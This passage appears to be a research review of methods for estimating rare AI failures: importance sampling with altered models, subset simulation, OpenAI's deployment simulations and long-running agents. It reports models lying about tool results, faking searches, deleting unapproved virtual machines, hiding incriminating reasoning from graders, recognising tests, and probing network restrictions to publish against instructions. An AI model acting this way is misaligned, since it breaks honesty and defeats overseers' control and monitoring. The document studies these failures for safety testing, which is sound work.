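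A graded score would need fewer repetitions. Testers could save the state of a long run at many points, sample the agent's next action repeatedly at each, and record the highest chance of a forbidden action. They would still have to complete long runs to obtain the later states. Predicting longer runs from shorter ones would also require an assumption about how these scores change as a run goes on, which testers could check only against full-length runs. They also could not treat the steps of one run as independent queries.

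Schwarzer and Niekum's grid experiment comes closest to this. In one version, they scored each layout by the agent's average result over one to sixteen complete episodes, without calculating exact probabilities. Their training still reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 6.5 to 29.7. But every episode was short and produced a numerical score, and they forecast results for more layouts, not for longer episodes.

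## Sampling from altered models and from intermediate states to find rare failures

Anthropic's forecasts start from the chance that each query produces a harmful answer, and measuring a small chance takes many samples. Testers can reduce the number of samples in two ways. They can sample from an altered version of the model that fails more often, then correct the estimate for the alteration. They can also save runs that have come partway towards a failure and restart from those points.

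### Importance sampling

Suppose a model answers a query harmfully once in 10,000 attempts. A set of 500 samples from this model would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful answers. An altered copy might answer the same query harmfully 20% of the time, so 500 of its answers would include about 100 harmful ones. But the 20% is the copy's failure rate, and the testers want to estimate the original model's.

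Importance sampling makes the correction by weighting each answer. Let p(x) be the probability that the original model writes answer x, and q(x) the probability that the altered copy writes it. Let h(x) be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if not. From k answers written by the copy, the estimate is

(1/k) × Σ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ)

Testers can calculate both probabilities by running the finished answer through each model and multiplying the probabilities of its tokens.

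The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average. To see why, average one term of the sum over everything the copy might write:

Σ q(x) × [p(x) / q(x)] × h(x) = Σ p(x) × h(x)

The copy's probabilities cancel, leaving the original model's chance of a harmful answer. This works as long as the copy can write every harmful answer that the original can.

In the best case, the copy makes every harmful answer exactly 2,000 times as likely. All harmful answers then have a weight of 1/2,000, and 500 samples estimate the original rate with a relative standard error of 9%. Ordinary sampling would need about 1.25 million answers to match that precision. Real alterations increase the probability of some harmful answers more than others, so they reduce the number of samples needed by less.

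### Choosing the altered model

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, by a team from New York University and Columbia University, applies this method to harmful answers. The team changes a model's internal activity as it writes, so that it refuses less often. A stronger change produces harmful answers more often, but those answers are less like the original model's, which makes the weights more uneven.

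Two further settings keep the copy close to the original. One mixes some of the original's probabilities into the copy's at every token. The other switches to the original after a certain number of tokens, and the original then finishes the answer.

The ideal copy would write only harmful answers, in the same proportions as the original, but building it would require already knowing which answers are harmful. The team instead collects answers from copies with randomly chosen settings, reweights the harmful ones to match the original's probabilities, and selects the settings that make the weighted answers most likely. It selects the settings using a tenth of the queries and then applies them to all the queries.

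### Tests on 313 harmful queries

The team tested five open models with up to about 14 billion parameters on 313 harmful queries from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of requests that models should refuse. The queries contained no tricks to get around a refusal. To obtain reference values, the team sampled 10,000 answers to each query from each original model and had another model judge them:

| Model | Queries with a harmful answer when the model always picks its likeliest token | Queries with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples |
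|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column depends heavily on the judge. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would mark about 63% of queries as having a harmful answer even if the model never gave one. The paper acknowledges that such judges make mistakes. Importance sampling doesn't correct these mistakes, because it estimates how often the judge would flag an answer as harmful.

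Importance sampling with 500 to 1,000 answers from the altered copies gave estimates that mostly agreed with the reference values. The team reports that the method uses 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴.

At that level, though, the reference values are very rough. A query with a true probability of 10⁻⁴ produces one harmful answer in 10,000 on average, but after seeing one harmful answer in 10,000, the 95% confidence interval for the true probability runs from about 0.03 to 5.6 in 10,000. The comparison also left out queries whose reference value was zero, which would exclude about 37% of queries with a true probability of 10⁻⁴. The results therefore show that importance sampling can find the right order of magnitude, but not that it is precise.

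The method can also produce much smaller estimates, such as 5 × 10⁻¹² for Phi-4 on one query, a value too small to check by ordinary sampling.

In a second experiment, the team estimated how often two of the models flattered the user or made up facts, using 20 harmless but leading questions for each behaviour. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer behaviour.

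The team also used the method to study how much the wording of a query matters. It had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 queries. For one query, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst paraphrase. Picking the highest of 25 estimates exaggerates such differences, but ordinary sampling confirmed that they were real. On a subset of 100 queries, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer in 100 attempts to 11% of the original queries and 61% of the worst paraphrases. A precise estimate for one wording can therefore say little about how the model responds to the same request from other users. (Estimates for many queries could replace the fixed sentences that Anthropic's forecasts relied on.)

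### When the altered model misses some failures

Importance sampling can give the correct answer on average even when almost every individual estimate is wrong. Suppose the original model fails once in 10,000 attempts, and the failure is equally likely to happen in way A or way B. The altered copy produces A in half of its attempts but B only once in 100,000.

With 500 samples, there is a 99.5% chance that B never appears. The estimate is then about half the true rate. Because the observed failures all have the same weight, the testers would calculate a standard error of only about 4%. In the other 0.5% of cases, a single B with a weight of 5 raises the estimate to about 100 times the true rate. The estimate is correct on average only because of these rare overestimates.

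Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate the two sources of error. If r is the altered copy's failure rate and D is the variance of the weights among its failures, divided by the square of their mean, then the squared relative error of an estimate from k samples is

(1/k) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

Making failures more common shrinks the first term. The second term is zero only if the copy makes all failures more likely by the same factor. In the example with A and B, D is about 12,500, but the testers would calculate a D of zero from any sample without a B. They therefore can't use the observed weights to show that the copy covers every kind of failure.

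Iterative unalignment trains the altered copy in steps that reward it for moving towards the failure and penalise it for departing from the original model's probabilities. When the observed weights become too uneven, the method increases the penalty.

Yang and colleagues use a reward that rises as a failure becomes more likely, because early in training the copy almost never fails, so the failure itself can't be the reward. For an agent that obtains extra permissions and then deletes data, they suggest rewarding the delete command, since every such failure includes one. Rewarding some harmless runs as well does little harm, but missing some failures is much worse, because the penalty can't bring those failures back.

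To check the estimates, Yang and colleagues needed rare events with known probabilities. They mostly used the appearance of a particular token in a text of 10 to 50 tokens. The model gives that token a probability at every position, whether or not it writes the token, so adding up these probabilities gives an accurate reference value even for a one-in-a-billion event.

The tests covered 319 events on GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma-2 with 2.6 billion parameters. For 60 GPT-2 events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, estimates from 128 samples were typically within a factor of 15 of the true value in 95% of repetitions. Counting the computation used to train the copy, the method needed about 1/5,700 as much computation as ordinary sampling to estimate the probability of the median event in this range to within a factor of ten 95% of the time.

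The savings were much smaller for complicated or less rare events. When three tokens had to appear in any order, the method saved at most a factor of 11. For events with probabilities above about 10⁻⁴, it often took more computation than ordinary sampling, because each event needed its own training run of 38,400 texts. Real failures are also harder to define than the appearance of a token, and their true probabilities are usually unknown.

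### Extrapolating from partly altered models

Logit path extrapolation, a method from May 2026, estimates the original model's failure rate without weights. It blends the next-token scores of the original and altered models in different proportions and measures how often each blend fails. As the original's share grows, the logarithm of the failure rate falls roughly in a straight line. Testers fit the line to blends that still fail often enough to measure, then extend it to the original model.

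The reported saving of up to 30 times fewer samples comes from a different kind of test. The test used harmful prompts that a 4-billion-parameter model had refused 100 times in a row, and measured how well a method could predict which of them would produce a harmful answer within 100,000 attempts. A method can sort prompts well and still estimate the probability of a harmful answer badly, for instance if every estimate is ten times too high. Logit path extrapolation also did better than importance sampling in this test, but the importance sampling was done from the fully altered model, without the tuning that the New York team found important.

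The straight line is an observed pattern, and there is no proof that it must hold. If the altered model nearly always fails in one way and the original in another, the blends mostly show how the altered model's kind of failure becomes rarer and can miss the original's. Extrapolating along the line may then greatly underestimate the true failure rate.

### Why long runs defeat simple weighting

A run's weight is the product of the probability ratios at every step. Even ratios close to 1 can multiply to a very large or very small number, so the weights become more uneven as runs get longer.

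Statisticians measure this unevenness with the second moment of the weight, which is the average of its square. The average weight is always 1, so the second moment is 1 if all weights are equal and larger if they vary. If each step multiplies the second moment by 1.001, after n steps it is 1.001^n:

| Steps | Second moment | Weighted runs worth about 100 equally weighted ones |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.1 | 111 |
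| 1,000 | 2.7 | 272 |
| 5,000 | 148 | 14,800 |
| 10,000 | about 22,000 | 2.2 million |
| 20,000 | about 480 million | 48 billion |

Even a slight alteration produces a factor of 1.001. If the original agent chooses between two actions with equal probability, an altered agent only has to choose them 51.6% and 48.4% of the time. This would hardly make failures more common, yet over 10,000 steps it would ruin the estimate. Agents also write many tokens per action, and every altered token adds a ratio.

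Only the model's own choices enter the product. In the same situation, the replies of tools and users are equally likely whichever model is acting, so their probabilities cancel. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* includes a formula of this kind for multi-turn conversations but does not test it.

The table doesn't apply to every alteration. An ideal copy would have no growth among its failures, because every failing run would get the same weight. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, the savings for the rarest events stayed large at 10, 30 and 50 tokens. They think this may be because their penalty limits how far the copy departs from the original at every token. But an agent's run is far longer than 50 tokens, and a copy close enough to the ideal over thousands of steps would be very hard to train.

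### Remedies for the curse of horizon

Researchers in reinforcement learning call this growth the "curse of horizon". It arises in off-policy evaluation, which uses records of one decision-making program to predict how well another would do. For example, researchers could use records of doctors' past decisions to evaluate a new treatment rule without trying it on any patient. Here too, the weights are products of probability ratios over all the decisions.

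One remedy is to leave out ratios that can't affect the result. If an agent deletes a database at step 300, the weight is the product of only the first 300 ratios. This helps with early failures, but the weight for a failure in the third week is still the product of a very large number of ratios.

Another approach is to weight situations instead of whole histories. If many histories lead to the same situation, the evaluator only needs to know how much more often one program reaches it than the other. This ratio replaces the product, but the evaluator has to estimate it from data. This works well when a few numbers describe everything that matters, such as a robot's position and speed. But an agent's situation includes its files, messages and notes, so two runs will almost never reach exactly the same one.

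Evaluators can also train a model to predict the outcome and use the weights only to correct the prediction's errors. If the predictions are good, the corrections are small and large weights distort the estimate less. But there are few examples of rare failures to train on. Capping the largest weights is simpler, but it lowers the estimated failure rate, and the runs it discounts may be those with a kind of failure the altered model rarely produces.

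For the agent that looks after servers, altering only a short part of the run may be more practical. Testers could let the original agent work normally until hour 400, save the state, and use the altered agent for the next 100 steps. If the second moment grows by a factor of 1.001 per step, it would be about 1.1 after those 100 steps. By repeating this from many normal runs, testers could estimate the chance of a failure in those steps, and by doing it at several points, they could see whether the hazard rate changes over the month. They would still need long runs to reach the later starting points.

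### Splitting a rare failure into stages

Splitting, also called subset simulation, doesn't alter the model at all. Testers define a series of stages that lead towards the failure, and start a batch of ordinary runs. They save the runs that reach the first stage, restart many copies from those saved states, and see how many reach the second stage. They continue like this until some runs fail. The estimated failure rate is the product of the shares that passed each stage:

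P(failure) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2 given stage 1) × … × P(failure given the last stage)

Suppose there are six stages, the last being the failure itself, and each has a 10% chance given the one before. The failure then has a probability of one in a million. With 1,000 runs per stage, the squared relative error of each share is 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000), or 0.009. The six stages add up to 0.054, so the relative standard error of the product is about 23%. The testers need 6,000 partial runs, whereas ordinary sampling would need more than 18 million full runs for the same precision.

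This calculation assumes that the 1,000 runs at each stage are independent examples of how the original system behaves after reaching that stage. In practice, about 100 runs pass each stage, and the testers start ten copies of each, which share everything that happened before the restart. If this gives the copies' results a correlation of 0.3, the standard error rises from 23% to about 42%. The standard error can be larger still after several stages, because the last batch may descend from only a few of the original runs.

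Yang and colleagues saw this happen with text. They tried a related method that generates many texts in parallel, repeatedly copying the beginnings that seem most likely to lead to the target token and dropping the others. On ten events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁶, it was 0.87 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. Copies of a few promising beginnings had crowded out the rest. They tested only one implementation, and the method competes with their own, so this is weak evidence against splitting in general.

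### Subset simulation with language models

Two projects from 2026 applied subset simulation to language models. Both use its stages to search among inputs, and neither restarts an agent partway through a run.

RARETRAP, the method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, looks for prompts that make a model write far too much or repeat itself. It turns random numbers into strings of tokens and uses these as prompts. The search moves through stages, each requiring a longer or more repetitive reply than the last. When a prompt reaches a stage, RARETRAP makes small changes to the random numbers behind it to find new prompts that also reach that stage. The model always picks the most likely next token, so all the variation comes from the prompts.

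The method needs only a model's replies, so it also works on commercial models. The researchers tested ten open models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and report that as few as 200 replies were enough to find the behaviour and estimate its probability. With so few replies, the estimate can only be rough. If they formed two independent batches of 100, and each reply had a 10% chance of success, the standard error would be 42% of the estimate.

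The probability also refers to these artificial prompts, which few users would write. The paper presents its figures as a way to compare models under the same conditions, not as estimates of how common the behaviour is in deployment.

In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) measure progress towards a failure when no obvious scale exists. They collect examples of failures and normal cases, look at how a neural network represents them internally, and score new cases by how close their representations are to those of the failures.

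The first test of this method used a program that recognises handwritten digits, and estimated how often small random changes to an image made the program misread the digit. The average error was 400 to 500 times smaller than with a traditional version of subset simulation, which overestimated the rate more than twofold. But the average failure rate was 0.4%, which ordinary sampling could estimate with a 10% relative standard error from about 25,000 samples. The test therefore shows that the learned score works, but not that the method can handle very rare failures.

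They then estimated how often attempts to persuade a model to break its safety rules would succeed. Attacks succeeded 5% to 25% of the time, so the researchers made successes rare by assuming that few users were attackers, for example one in 1,000. On average, their estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6%, although the reference values were uncertain by about 28%.

This close agreement is less impressive than it looks. The stages lead to a substitute event, a high score, and the researchers convert its probability into that of a successful attack by multiplying by precision/recall. Precision is the share of high scores that are successful attacks, and recall is the share of successful attacks that have high scores. By Bayes' rule,

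precision / recall = P(successful attack) / P(high score)

Labelled data good enough to measure this ratio already provide most of the information needed for the estimate. The researchers' error was about 42% when they applied the ratio from one kind of attack to another, and 2.9% after they recalculated the ratio with data on the new attack.

Wang and colleagues also prove a bound that holds even if testers choose the stages as they go or stop early. With 95% confidence, the estimate is at most 20 times the true value. The bound doesn't limit how far the estimate can fall below the true value, and underestimation is the more dangerous error in a safety test.

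### What splitting would require for agents

To restart an agent partway through a run, testers have to restore everything it depends on, including its conversation, notes, files, databases, running programs and the state of any service it uses. They can save all of this in a simulated company, but not when the agent uses outside services. For example, they can't undo an email the agent has sent, and the recipient may already have replied.

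Restarted copies also have to behave differently from one another. Repeated runs of the same coding task usually diverged almost at once, so this may happen without extra effort. But different wording doesn't guarantee different outcomes, and copies that inherit the same mistaken plan may all carry it out.

The harder requirement is a measure of progress towards the failure. The ideal measure would be the chance that the run will eventually fail, given everything that has happened so far, but Yang and colleagues point out that at the start of a run this is the number the testers are trying to find. Testers have to settle for signs that a failure is getting closer. If they are worried that the server agent will delete the only copy of a customer's data, the successive signs might be that the disk fills up, the agent gets permission to delete files, and it starts listing files to remove.

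A failure may not pass through those stages. Suppose half of all deletions happen because the agent mistypes a folder's name during routine work. The testers would concentrate their runs on full disks and almost never see the typing mistake, so they would usually estimate about half the true rate. As with an altered model that misses one kind of failure, they could not tell from the results that their estimate was too low.

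Splitting also still requires month-long runs. With six stages and 1,000 runs per stage, about 900 runs in the first batch would never reach the first stage and have to continue for the full 30 days. Those runs alone would take 648,000 machine hours, about 15 times as many as the 59 failure-free runs needed to show a failure rate below 5%. But ordinary sampling would take about 13 billion hours to measure a one-in-a-million failure rate as precisely as splitting does. The company would therefore benefit from splitting only if it cared about failures much rarer than its 5% limit.

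## OpenAI's simulated deployments: predicted and observed misbehaviour rates

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) predicted how often new OpenAI models would misbehave in ChatGPT, then measured how often the models did so after release. By contrast, researchers have checked the methods for forecasting rare failures only against other test data.

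### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The method, deployment simulation, has four steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message. This part is the prefix.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, fix a grading procedure for each kind, and calculate the share of replies it flags. This share is the forecast.
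4. After release, apply the same procedure to the new model's real replies.

The prefixes are a random sample of ordinary use, so the share of bad replies can serve directly as a forecast. Tests that use difficult prompts can't be used this way because they produce far more failures than ordinary traffic does.

The grader was another model, GPT-5 Thinking, which judged only the last reply. The rates below therefore measure how often the grader flagged a reply. If it misses some misbehaviour both before and after release, the forecast will still look accurate.

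### The test on GPT-5.4

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations with four models released between August 2025 and March 2026. They left out business customers, conversations with uploaded files and users who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved harmful content, such as hate or help with violence, and nine involved misaligned behaviour, such as lying about what a tool had returned.

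The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers publicly registered their forecasts and statistical tests on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they corrected two errors in the forecasts they were comparing with their own, and both corrections made their own method look worse.

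Developers will often want to know whether a misbehaviour is about to become more or less common. OpenAI's older test, Challenging Prompts, consists of real prompts that led earlier models to misbehave, and covers nine kinds of harmful content. Comparing all nine over three releases gives 27 comparisons, and in 13 of them the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of the 13 (92%), and the older test did so in seven (54%).

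This advantage rests on few cases. The two methods differed on only five of the 13 large changes, and three of those concerned extremism, where the older test had found no failures in any model and so predicted no change. In the other 14 comparisons, the simulation was right eight times and the older test nine. Developers can't know before release which changes will be large, so it is more useful for them to know how often the simulation is right when it predicts a large change. Going by the published rates, it predicted a change of at least 1.5-fold about 12 times and got the direction right in ten of them.

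Across all the releases, the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the research. The results for GPT-5.4 varied widely:

| Flagged replies per 100,000 | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
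| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, was too low by a factor of 21. Assuming that GPT-5.2's rate would continue would have been wrong by a factor of three. Nine of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were off by a factor of more than 1.5, and all nine were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high.

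### Comparison with a forecast of no change

The main registered hypothesis was that the simulation would do better than assuming no change from the previous model. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast p against the observed rate θ with

−[θ × ln(p) + (1 − θ) × ln(1 − p)]

A lower score is better, and the expected score is lowest when the forecast equals the true rate. The simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories but slightly worse on average, so the results did not support the hypothesis (p = 0.66).

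Three categories account for most of this result. The simulation scored much worse on fabricated facts, better by almost as much on lying about tools, and worse on calculator hacking. The differences in the other 17 categories nearly cancelled out. The three categories matter most partly because the score gives more weight to common behaviours. A forecast for extremism that was 3.5 times too low was penalised far less than one for fabricated facts that was 2.5 times too low, because fabricated facts were about 70 times as common in GPT-5.4's behaviour.

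A forecast of no change is also hard to beat when rates change little. The simulation had a smaller error than that forecast in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5-fold, but in only three of the other nine.

The simulation scored better than rate forecasts from Challenging Prompts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). But the team had corrected the competing forecasts after seeing the outcomes, so they do not treat this as a confirmed result. The competing forecasts were also weak, because each came from a two-parameter line fitted to only three earlier models.

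### Imperfect simulation and changed conversations

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the real product, or because people use the new model differently. To separate these, Williams and colleagues ran another simulation after release, in which GPT-5.4 continued conversations from its own deployment. The ratio of forecast to observed rate is then a product of two ratios:

forecast / observed = (rate on GPT-5.2's prefixes / rate on GPT-5.4's prefixes) × (rate on GPT-5.4's prefixes / observed rate)

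All the simulated rates are for replies by GPT-5.4. The first ratio shows the effect of using older conversations, and the second shows the effect of imperfect simulation. These effects can partly cancel, so an accurate forecast doesn't guarantee that both are small.

Most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came from imperfect simulation. With a perfect simulation, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main cause was running the model through different software from ChatGPT's, a problem they have since fixed.

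For a typical category of misbehaviour, the rate varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models. This suggests using the most recent conversations in the simulation, though changes to ChatGPT's standing instructions may explain some of the variation. None of these releases greatly changed what users could do with ChatGPT, so the results don't show how well the method would work after a major new feature was added.

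OpenAI has continued to use the method, but it did not check its next forecasts, for GPT-5.5, against real use. According to the company's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, the simulation had changed too much for a fair comparison. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on that model's own conversations, the median error was 1.2-fold for harmful content and 1.5-fold for misaligned behaviour.

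For GPT-5.6, OpenAI compared simulations of the old and new models instead of comparing a simulation with real traffic. If the simulation shows half the true rate for both models, it still gives the right relative change, but it understates the absolute rate, which a company needs to decide whether a risk is acceptable.

### Behaviour too rare for the sample

OpenAI says the method's limit in these experiments is a behaviour that occurs in about one in 200,000 messages. The GPT-5.4 forecasts used a sample of about 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations. If the simulation produces one reply per conversation, a behaviour this rare should appear once on average, and has a 37% chance of not appearing. It would have to be three times as common to have a 95% chance of appearing.

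Estimating a rate to within ±20% requires about 96 flagged replies, which means a rate of 48 per 100,000 in a sample of about 200,000. Only six of the 20 behaviours were at least that common in GPT-5.4. The forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 for calculator hacking corresponds to three or four flagged replies. But chance can't explain why the forecast was too low, since the observed rate would have produced about 70.

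A behaviour that occurs once in 200,000 messages would occur about 5,000 times in a billion. To estimate rates below the limit, Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the conversations likely to lead to misbehaviour and then correcting for the bias, but they leave this to future work.

Finding unexpected kinds of misbehaviour also takes a large sample. The team predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misalignment in more than about one in 35,000 replies. They assumed that their automated search would notice anything that occurred at least ten times in 700,000 real conversations. A behaviour with a rate of one in 35,000 would occur about 20 times on average, with only a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. They chose 0.5% to keep the total chance of error at 5% across up to ten new kinds.

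The search found no new kinds of misbehaviour, as predicted. The only new kind in the whole period was calculator hacking, which appeared with GPT-5.1. A simulation would have revealed it before release, but the team established this only afterwards. One fairly common behaviour is also little evidence of how well the search finds others.

### Models that recognise a test

Measured rates can also be misleading if a model behaves differently when it thinks someone is testing it. OpenAI reports that this has already affected some alignment evaluations. More samples don't help, because every sample comes from a situation the model may recognise as artificial.

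Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's real conversations with simulated ones and with conventional alignment tests, which look for scheming or for cheating on tasks:

| | Real use | Simulation | Alignment tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of GPT-5.2 judges the conversation to be a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | about 100% |
| The model's reasoning mentions being tested for alignment | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 27% |
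| The model reasons about how it is being overseen | 0.12% | 0.08% | 62% to 76% |

The figure was also near 100% for ordinary coding and mathematics tests. Obvious features such as exam-style questions seemed to reveal that most of these were tests.

The simulation therefore resembles real use much more closely than conventional tests do. But the comparison doesn't show how much recognising a test changes misbehaviour rates, because conventional tests also contain more difficult situations. The last two measures depend on what the model writes in its reasoning, so they would miss a model that noticed the test without mentioning it. A long run could make the test easier for an agent to recognise, since the agent has more chances to notice a tool that responds oddly.

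### Using public conversations

Only OpenAI has access to ChatGPT's private traffic. To see whether outsiders could use the method, the team repeated it with WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users had agreed to have their conversations published in return for free access to ChatGPT models.

Predictions based on 100,000 WildChat conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private traffic. The WildChat predictions were right about which of two models would do better 64% of the time. Outsiders usually can't see a model's reasoning either. For misaligned behaviour, hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1.

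*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) describes a larger version of this experiment with five models. About 95% of the predictions were within a factor of 11 of the real rate, which is enough to tell common failures from rare ones but not to estimate a risk precisely. Calculator hacking appeared in GPT-5.1's replies at a similar rate to that in its real deployment, although older models had written the prefixes. Conversations with older models can therefore be used to find misbehaviour that is new in a later model.

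Predictions were worst for the six behaviours most closely related to agents, such as lying about tools. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large for these six as for the other categories. This is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6-fold for all eight kinds of misaligned behaviour, including these six, though the two figures may use different kinds of average. But WildChat is clearly a poor source for long tasks, since about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages.

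Sheahan and Carroll also ranked models from several companies by how often a judge found any fault in their replies to WildChat prompts. For the 11 models tested both ways, the ranking was almost the same as that from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in longer, invented conversations. Single replies might therefore reveal a general tendency that also shows up in longer tests. But Sheahan and Carroll point out that Petri's overall scores, like the WildChat ones, may mostly reflect ordinary failures, in which case the agreement would be weak evidence about rare and serious ones.

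### From one reply to a long run

The forecasts give an average rate per reply, not the chance that a long conversation contains a failure. GPT-5.4 lied about tools in about 207 of every 100,000 replies. If every reply carried the same independent risk, 19% of 100-reply conversations would contain such a lie. If the lies were concentrated in a few conversations, the share would be much lower. Testers could group the simulated replies by prefix length to see whether the risk rises as conversations get longer.

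Even then, the prefix would come from an earlier model, so the simulation shows how a new model behaves at message 50 of a conversation it did not conduct. This is similar to starting a coding agent from the developers' code instead of code it wrote itself.

In chat, the difference may not matter much. When Williams and colleagues replaced GPT-5.2's conversations with GPT-5.4's, they changed both what users wrote and which model had written the earlier replies. No rate changed by more than about 2.5-fold. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns instead of one did not meaningfully improve the forecasts either. This could be because users write half of each chat, or because simulation errors hid any improvement.

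An agent's own actions have a much larger effect on what happens later. Suppose the company replaces its server agent with a new version that has a 0.1% chance at each step of giving itself administrator rights. The new version can delete data only if it has these rights, and then it has a 1% chance of doing so at each step. The old version never gave itself these rights, so the agent doesn't have them in any of the old version's prefixes.

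| Steps simulated from an old prefix | Runs in which the new agent deletes data |
|---|---|
| 1 | none |
| 10 | 0.04% |
| 1,000 | 59% |

A one-step simulation would reveal the unauthorised rights but no deletions, however many prefixes the company used. Simulating ten steps would hardly change the forecast, so the company might conclude that longer simulations weren't worth running. A preliminary test with a few extra turns therefore can't rule out failures that take hundreds of steps to develop.

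OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes some tests that use evolving conversations, in which simulated users respond to what the model writes about topics such as self-harm. It explains that this can reveal problems that emerge only over long exchanges.

### Simulating a coding agent's tools

Williams and colleagues extended the method to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, using about 120,000 runs by the company's employees. A run can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change files and outside services. Letting an unreleased model act on the live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict, so another model simulated the tools' responses.

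The simulator worked much better when it had four resources: the original run, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only access to network services. To measure realism, the team showed a judge model one real and one simulated ending to the same run and asked which was real. A judge that could not tell them apart would choose the simulated ending 50% of the time. The judge chose it 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these resources and 49.5% when it had all four.

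In these simulations, everything up to and including the user's final message is fixed, and the agent redoes everything it did after that message. It has to deal with the results of its own actions within that turn, so the test is closer to a long run than a single chat reply is.

A simulated response can also be realistic but wrong. If the simulator reports that a backup succeeded when the real service would have failed, the judge may not detect the error, and the agent will never encounter the failure. The original run is also a less useful guide when the new agent takes a different path, which is when the agent's behaviour is hardest to predict. In a later test with GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, as both agent and judge, the simulated ending won only 42% of the time.

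When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.4 on the model's own runs, the misbehaviour rates were roughly within the margin of error of the real ones. OpenAI forecast slightly more misalignment for GPT-5.5 than for GPT-5.4, nearly all of it minor. Serious actions, such as deleting cloud data without approval, occurred in 0.01% of simulated turns for both models. If the server agent took 1,000 turns a month, each with an independent 0.01% chance of such an action, about 10% of months would include at least one.

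OpenAI came closest to checking an agent forecast against real use with GPT-5.6 Sol. The simulation predicted more serious actions than with GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw increases of a similar size when it monitored its employees' use of the model. In one case, a user had approved the deletion of three virtual machines, and when the agent couldn't find them, it wiped three others without asking. Some of the prefixes came from a nearly finished version of the same model, so they were more like its own runs, but OpenAI could collect them only after employees had started using that version.

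OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. But the grader relies on the agent's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information there. Some of the drop could therefore come from misbehaviour becoming harder to detect.

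## Long-running agents in 2026: failures that short tests missed

OpenAI's simulated deployments start from past conversations and runs, so they mostly cover work of similar length. In 2026, the company began limited internal use of a model that could work alone for much longer than earlier ones, and its existing tests predicted the model's behaviour poorly.

### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) reports that a model misbehaved in ways the company's tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from the incidents. It then trained the model further, added monitoring and restored limited access.

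In one internal evaluation, OpenAI had told the model to share its results only on the company's messaging system, but the model followed the task's own instructions, which asked for public posting. Its network restrictions should have blocked this, but the model spent an hour looking for a weakness in them, found one and published the results. Earlier models had given up on publishing.

A more persistent model can get round a restriction more often, even if it is no better at any single attempt. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success. A model that gives up after three attempts succeeds in about 3% of runs, while one that makes 60 attempts succeeds in about 45%. If testers stopped the second model after ten attempts, they would measure a rate of about 10%. Clean records from earlier models are weak evidence about a more persistent one, because the earlier models stopped trying once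 they gave up, however long the run lasted.

The hour is also a single observation. If the chance of success was the same in every minute, one success after an hour gives a 95% confidence interval of 16 minutes to 40 hours for the average time to success. OpenAI doesn't say how many other runs made similar attempts and failed, and including those would raise the estimate.

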